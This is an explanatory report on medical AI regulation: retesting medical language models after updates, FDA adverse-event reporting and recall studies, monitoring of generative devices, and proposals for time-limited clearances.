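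### Measured changes in medical language models

Language models have improved quickly on medical tasks, but they still make some serious errors. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on conversations about stroke care in October 2025 and newer models in June 2026. The older group produced 27 unsupported false statements, 41 typing errors and 13 replies that looped or continued the conversation by themselves. The newer group produced six, four and none. However, the newer group still made three critical mistakes, and some of its models, notably Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to settle on a diagnosis or treatment before asking enough questions. These counts pool several models, so they show general progress but not what any one product gained or lost in an update.

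A change to a connected tool can matter as much as a new model. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy, with and without web search. Every model scored higher with search, reaching between 84% and 95%. Search helped even on questions for which an outdated or foreign rule was the easiest answer to find online, where the benchmark's developers had expected it to hurt.

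Some differences between versions are noise. When the developers ran one model twice without changing anything, the results differed on 8 of 284 items. An evaluator who finds eight changed answers after an update therefore cannot attribute them to the update. The evaluator can run the old version twice to get a baseline for this variation.

The answer key may also need an update. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the revision only added something. An evaluator using last year's answers would mark the outdated content correct. If a new version has learned the revised guideline and the old one has not, the evaluator would record the improvement as a new error.

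### A retesting schedule and its cost

Suppose an independent evaluator retests a triage assistant that reads nurses' notes in emergency departments, where 5% of arrivals need a doctor at once. The evaluator will tolerate a loss of 2 points of sensitivity and wants no more than a 5% chance in a whole year of passing an update worse than that. If successive versions disagree on 10% of emergencies, the number of fresh cases depends on how often the company releases an update:

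| Updates a year | Fresh emergencies per update | Fresh emergencies a year | Arrivals needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 31,000 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 3,930 | 79,000 |
| 4 | 2,380 | 9,510 | 190,000 |
| 12 | 3,030 | 36,300 | 727,000 |

Monthly updates take 23 times as many emergencies as yearly ones, because the evaluator has to run more tests and also make each one stricter. A department with 200 arrivals a day sees 73,000 people a year, so it could not quite supply two updates. Ten such departments could do it with less than six weeks of arrivals. With two updates a year, the schedule could run like this:

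1. After every change, including any by the supplier of the underlying model, the company reruns a fixed set of past failures. This uses no fresh cases, but it can only show whether old faults have returned.
2. Every six months, the company submits one finished version, with any new cut-off already chosen on its own data.
3. The evaluator gathers 1,960 new emergencies and as many patients who could safely wait, so that it can also measure false alarms. Clinicians decide how urgent each case was without seeing the software's output.
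4. The evaluator runs the new version and every earlier approved version on these cases. The new version has to stay within the margin of each of them. Clinicians also review every emergency that the current version caught and the new one missed.
5. The company learns whether the version passed and then receives the used cases for development. A version that fails waits for the next batch.
6. The company can release an urgent correction at once, and the evaluator tests it on the next batch.
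7. Clinicians check the first 300 emergencies after each release. If sensitivity should be 90%, the company returns to the previous version if the new one missed 42 or more. This would wrongly withdraw a sound version about 2% of the time, but would almost always catch a fall to 80%.

The two tests and the checks after release use about 4,500 fresh emergencies a year. If three clinicians each spend five minutes on every case in the two tests, they need nearly 2,000 hours in total, more than one clinician's working year. Lenz notes that the FDA's discussion paper suggests periodic benchmarking after release. The six-monthly test would also serve that purpose, because it scores the current version on new patients even when nobody has deliberately changed the system.

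The schedule will delay some good updates, because a version exactly as good as its predecessors has at most an 80% chance of passing. It also requires more testing if the company replaces the underlying model and the versions disagree more often. At 20% disagreement, every number in the table doubles. The evaluator also needs working copies of the old versions, which a company may not have if its supplier has retired the model they ran on.

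Returning to an old version has its own risks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that grade search results, found that reversing a successful upgrade could lose more correct answers than the upgrade itself had lost. Emergency department nurses who have learned to rely on what the new version does well would have to relearn where the old one fails, so the company should tell them about a rollback as promptly as about an update.

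## Adverse events and recalls after release

Even a careful retest will miss some faults, and these will reach patients. Whether a regulator finds out depends on a chain of people, starting with whoever treats the patient.

Suppose software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency marks a man's X-ray as normal. The image goes to the end of the queue, and the radiologist who reads it overlooks a small tumour. Fourteen months later, another hospital diagnoses lung cancer. To report the software's role, someone there would have to look up the old X-ray, see that the tumour was already visible, find out that software had sorted the image, and suspect that it contributed to the mistake. If this happened to 1,000 patients, and staff looked up the old X-ray in 30% of cases, suspected the software in 20% of those, and reported 10% of their suspicions, the FDA would receive six reports.

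### Who has to report harm

The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, but only five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they do not have to report malfunctions. Reporting is voluntary for patients and doctors in private practice.

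These duties begin when someone learns of facts suggesting that a device was involved. In the X-ray example, the second hospital may not use the software, the first may never hear about the cancer, and the manufacturer cannot report an event it does not know about. The duties also cover only products that count as medical devices, so they do not apply to general-purpose chatbots or most note-writing tools.

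### What MAUDE contains on AI devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes grown from patients' samples (319 reports), and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone (275). Radiology software that flags urgent scans, like the program in the example, accounted for two reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but by its own counts the four most-reported product types accounted for 82%.

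A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, and its maker may be diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. MAUDE does not record how often people use each product, so 275 reports could come from ten thousand glucose readings or ten million.

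Companies classed 857 of the 943 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both death reports, the family gave no reason to think the glucose monitor was involved. One injury report concerned HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. A patient received a false negative result, later had serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. The company blamed an analyst's mistake rather than its software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this event, but this is debatable. The FDA's rules count user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and the hospital had relied on the false result, whether an analyst or the software caused it.

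All 943 reports also omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted the date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90% omitted the location, 22% the date and 13% the occupation. Without locations and dates, an investigator cannot tell whether a cluster of errors came from one hospital or followed one update.

### Why missed diagnoses, drift and unequal performance seldom appear

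A program with 90% sensitivity misses one sick patient in ten even when it works as designed, so a single missed diagnosis is not obviously a malfunction. If its sensitivity drifts down to 80% at a hospital that sees 100 strokes a year, it will miss 20 strokes instead of 10. With 30 doctors sharing those patients, few will see more than one miss.

Babic and colleagues describe a similar problem with probabilities. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Detecting this requires the results for all 100 patients, but MAUDE collects reports one event at a time.

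Unequal performance also appears only when someone compares groups. In the English study of eye-screening software, one system detected less of the disease in Black patients than in White patients, which no single missed case would have revealed. Staff who find a triage tool unhelpful are more likely to ignore it than to report it, so software can be useless without producing any reports.

To fill these gaps, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on major changes in a product's training data or conditions of use. The updates could also include the product's performance in different groups of patients. They would contain information that single-event reports cannot, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a company can only report changes it knows about. The figures would still come from the company. The researchers would also like independent investigations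 of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. Investigating afterwards would be safer, because waiting for an investigation could delay a warning to other hospitals.

### What counts as a recall

A company that finds a serious fault may recall its product, which in US law means removing it from the market or correcting it. For software, the correction is often a new version. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily, that the FDA rarely orders one, and that starting a recall can take a long time. A product with a clean record may therefore have no serious fault, a fault that nobody has found, or one that the company has not yet acted on.

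Researchers have used recalls to test whether weak evidence before release predicts problems afterwards, because recalls are public and easier to count than injuries. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). The study counted each recall number for each device as one event, for a total of 182 events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

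Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This percentage is a share of recall events. The share of devices with a recall was 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Many of the devices had not been on the market long enough to have a late recall, which raises the proportion of early ones.

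Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Devices from publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too fast. But large publicly traded companies probably also sell more scanners and other machines that can break, and have more staff to handle complaints, so their products could be recalled more often for reasons unrelated to haste.

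### Does weak evidence predict recalls?

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Network Open, June 2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed the 903 devices whose premarket evidence Windecker and colleagues had audited. Companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The last column of this table gives the researchers' estimates for a typical radiology product that includes hardware and has no reported safety problems, adjusted for other differences between devices.

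| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw figures, companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. Adjustment weakens the link considerably. For devices with missing information, the raw recall rate was 2.8 times that of devices with a study, but the adjusted hazard ratio, which compares recall rates over time, was 1.39. Its 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability, under the model, of containing the true value, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a somewhat lower risk, no difference, or more than three times the risk.

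Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls. They listed a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Their list does not include the explicit absence of a study, although if poor testing causes recalls, a device that definitely had no study should be at least as risky as one whose documents are unclear.

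Hardware probably explains part of the raw difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can overheat or have an electrical fault unrelated to its AI, and its maker may also have had less reason to run a clinical study. Suppose companies recall 12% of products with hardware and 2% of pure software, whether or not they had a clinical study. If 60% of the devices without a study include hardware, compared with 10% of those with one, the recall rates will be 8% and 3%. These are close to the real figures, even though the studies make no difference in this example.

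A recall may also have nothing to do with a device's AI model. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that companies attributed 75 (46%) to software, including 68 to software design. Another 37 were still under investigation, and most of the rest involved the device's design or manufacture. Even a software fault may lie outside the AI model, for example if a program displays the right result under the wrong patient's name.

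But the adjusted figure of 1.39 may be too low. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors, Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak or uncertain associations towards zero. They also adjusted for the safety problems reported for each device. If poor testing leads to problems in use that then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

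Lee and colleagues' estimate is higher, but they did not adjust for hardware. They also drew on much the same list of devices, so their study is not an independent confirmation. The raw association is real, but neither study shows how many recalls better testing would have prevented.

The answer would also not settle how much testing patients need. Recalls are a poor measure of inaccuracy, because a company with an inaccurate product may never discover the problem. Public reports help little, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Name matching could have missed some entries, but a hospital watching those sources would probably have had no warning before about half of the recalls.

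### How companies could monitor generative systems

In 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to Mondaq's *FDA continues focus on AI fronts, seeks public comment*, the agency warned that changes in patients, data or clinical practice can degrade performance. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests ways to monitor generative devices, including repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics notes that the agency also asks whether other software could do some of the supervision.

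Repeated benchmarking compares a product's new scores with thresholds set before release. It can detect that a supplier's update has made the product less accurate about drug doses, but not that patients have started asking about something the test does not cover, such as a drug released after clinicians wrote the questions. Innolitics' consultant has proposed having a language model write test cases for each hospital and automatically checking the product's answers every night. This would keep the questions more up to date, but a model can only write cases that resemble the information it already has, so the tests could still miss unexpected questions from real patients.

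Clinicians who review real conversations can find problems that nobody thought to test for. But they will find rare problems slowly unless they also seek out risky cases, as will the physicians in Utah who check a weekly sample of AI prescriptions. Transcripts also don't show what happens to the patient after the conversation. A reviewer may judge the advice to rest and take an antacid sensible without learning that the patient had a heart attack that night.

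Drift detection tracks changes in the product's inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages or the share of users it sends to an emergency department. If that share falls from 8% to 6%, the cause could be a fault in the new version or the end of the flu season, so the change has to be investigated. The method cannot detect errors that were present from the start and have stayed the same. It can also miss a change in what symptoms indicate. If a more dangerous strain of a virus causes the same cough and fever as the old one, patients' messages and the chatbot's replies will look the same, but the advice to stay at home will have become unsafe.

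A supervising program could read every conversation, which clinicians cannot do, and could stop a dangerous reply before the patient sees it. But if a chatbot had 100,000 conversations a month and ten contained dangerous advice, a program that wrongly stopped 1% of the safe ones would interrupt about 1,000 safe conversations to catch at most ten dangerous ones. The program might also miss the same emergencies that the chatbot misses, especially if both run on the same supplier's model.

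None of these four methods shows what happened to the patient. To learn that, someone must look up patients' later diagnoses or contact them, as researchers did by telephone in the Nairobi trial of an AI assistant. Calling 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot users each month for five minutes each would take about 83 hours a month, which most companies could afford, although many users might not answer.

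The work is also hard to assign. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers should share it with clinicians, health-care institutions, professional societies and others. A manufacturer can see its product's output at every hospital but usually not what happened to the patients. A hospital can look up its own patients' outcomes but cannot tell whether the same error has occurred elsewhere. The American College of Radiology is developing ideas for accrediting imaging practices that oversee their AI before, during and after deployment. Even an accredited practice would need to pool its results with others' to find a rare fault. Members of an FDA advisory committee suggested a central database of errors in generative devices, according to RAPS. The database would help with pooling, but it would have many of MAUDE's gaps if it relied on people to notice errors.

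### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

In its 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz cites earlier guidance as allowing such trade-offs. That guidance covers premarket approval and De Novo applications, and deals with remaining questions about effectiveness.

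Testers cannot try every conversation that a chatbot might have, and a released product soon handles far more cases than any trial could. A product with 10,000 users a day would take three days to reach the 30,000 cases without harm needed to rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000. Patients would also get useful products sooner. Innolitics' consultant adds that companies could pay for monitoring out of sales, whereas they have to fund a premarket study before they have earned anything.

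These are real advantages, but the 30,000 cases are evidence only if someone finds out how each one ended. The consultant also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product after release anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up evidence in exchange for monitoring that would happen without the trade. The agency would gain only if it required more monitoring than companies would do voluntarily, and could enforce the requirement.

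The main objection is that patients bear the risk while evidence accumulates. If 20,000 people a month use a product with an undiscovered fault that seriously harms one in 1,000 of them, and monitoring takes six months to reveal it, the fault will harm 120 people. Clinical trial participants have agreed to take part, and an independent board can often stop the trial early. People who use an authorised product are likely to assume testing is over.

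Companies may also fail to complete the studies they promise. In 2012, after many reports of injuries from surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the mesh's safety. Most stopped selling it instead. In April 2019, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they still had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The study requirement eventually led to the mesh's removal from sale, but surgeons kept implanting it for seven years in the meantime.

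Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues studied, 108 were still open when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall does not necessarily mean that hospitals are still using the faulty version. Software should be easier to withdraw than an implant, because a company can switch off a program on its own servers within minutes. But a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around a triage assistant may be unable to manage without it at short notice, particularly if staff have lost practice at triage.

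A few months before its paper appeared, the FDA rejected a trade of this kind when it denied a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. According to Serebrov (2026), in *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*, a manufacturer would have qualified if it already had a clearance for a similar device and a robust plan for monitoring after release. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency refused in a letter dated 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release.

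The FDA also doubted that a company's earlier clearance was good evidence about its next product. In its letter, quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that a manufacturer with a clearance may not even have experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. The American College of Radiology had warned that companies new to FDA regulation might wrongly decide that their products qualified for the exemption, according to comments quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai replies that it never aimed to reduce safeguards and that American patients are harmed by slower access to new tools.

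Despite this refusal, the FDA could still decide differently on generative devices. The petition would have removed the premarket review altogether, while the discussion paper considers relaxing it. Generative devices are also harder to test fully before release, which makes evidence from real use more valuable. But they are harder to monitor too, because a conversation with a patient at home often produces nothing like a radiologist's final report, which a company can compare with its software's output.

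Whether the trade is reasonable therefore depends on what remains uncertain. If it is unclear whether patients understand a product's explanations of their test results, the company can ask them after release, and most misunderstandings will do little harm before someone corrects them. If it is unclear whether the product recognises heart attacks that cause no chest pain, monitoring will reveal failures slowly, and each failure could kill a patient. The FDA could also limit how many patients are exposed by authorising a product for a few hospitals until the first results are in.

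### Clearances that expire

A 510(k) clearance does not expire, so if a company never produces the promised evidence, its product stays on sale unless the FDA acts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or issue "time-limited clearances that lapse without confirmatory data". An expiry date would penalize delay, which now carries no penalty, because the company would have to stop selling the product when its clearance lapsed.

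Drug regulation shows why automatic expiry of approvals might matter. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that further research confirmed its benefit. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. If the approval had lapsed automatically without a successful trial, the company would have had to persuade the FDA to renew it.

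Lee and colleagues do not work out the details. For a triage assistant, the FDA could grant a two-year clearance and specify the study, pass mark and independent evaluator in advance. Two years would be ample for measuring accuracy, since a busy emergency department sees enough urgent cases within weeks. Measuring rare harm would take much longer, because evaluators would have to follow tens of thousands of patients. A short first term would also suit the timing of recalls, since Lee and colleagues found that 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year and another 4.8% over the next four.

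An expiry date could hurt patients if a good product lapsed because a small company enrolled people too slowly. The FDA would then face pressure from hospitals and patients to grant extensions, and routine extensions would defeat the purpose of the expiry date. A gradual lapse would be easier to enforce. The company would first lose the right to sign up new customers, and hospitals already using the product would get several months to switch to another. If evidence of serious harm emerged, the FDA would still need to stop use at once.

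The EU's device regulation offers a partial precedent for temporary clearances, since its certificates last at most five years. However, renewal does not necessarily require a new clinical study, and the manufacturer pays the notified body that decides whether to renew. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorize temporary clearances. It would also have to decide whether a product with a temporary clearance could serve as a predicate. If it could, a competitor might obtain a permanent clearance by comparison with a product that later lost its temporary one for lack of evidence.
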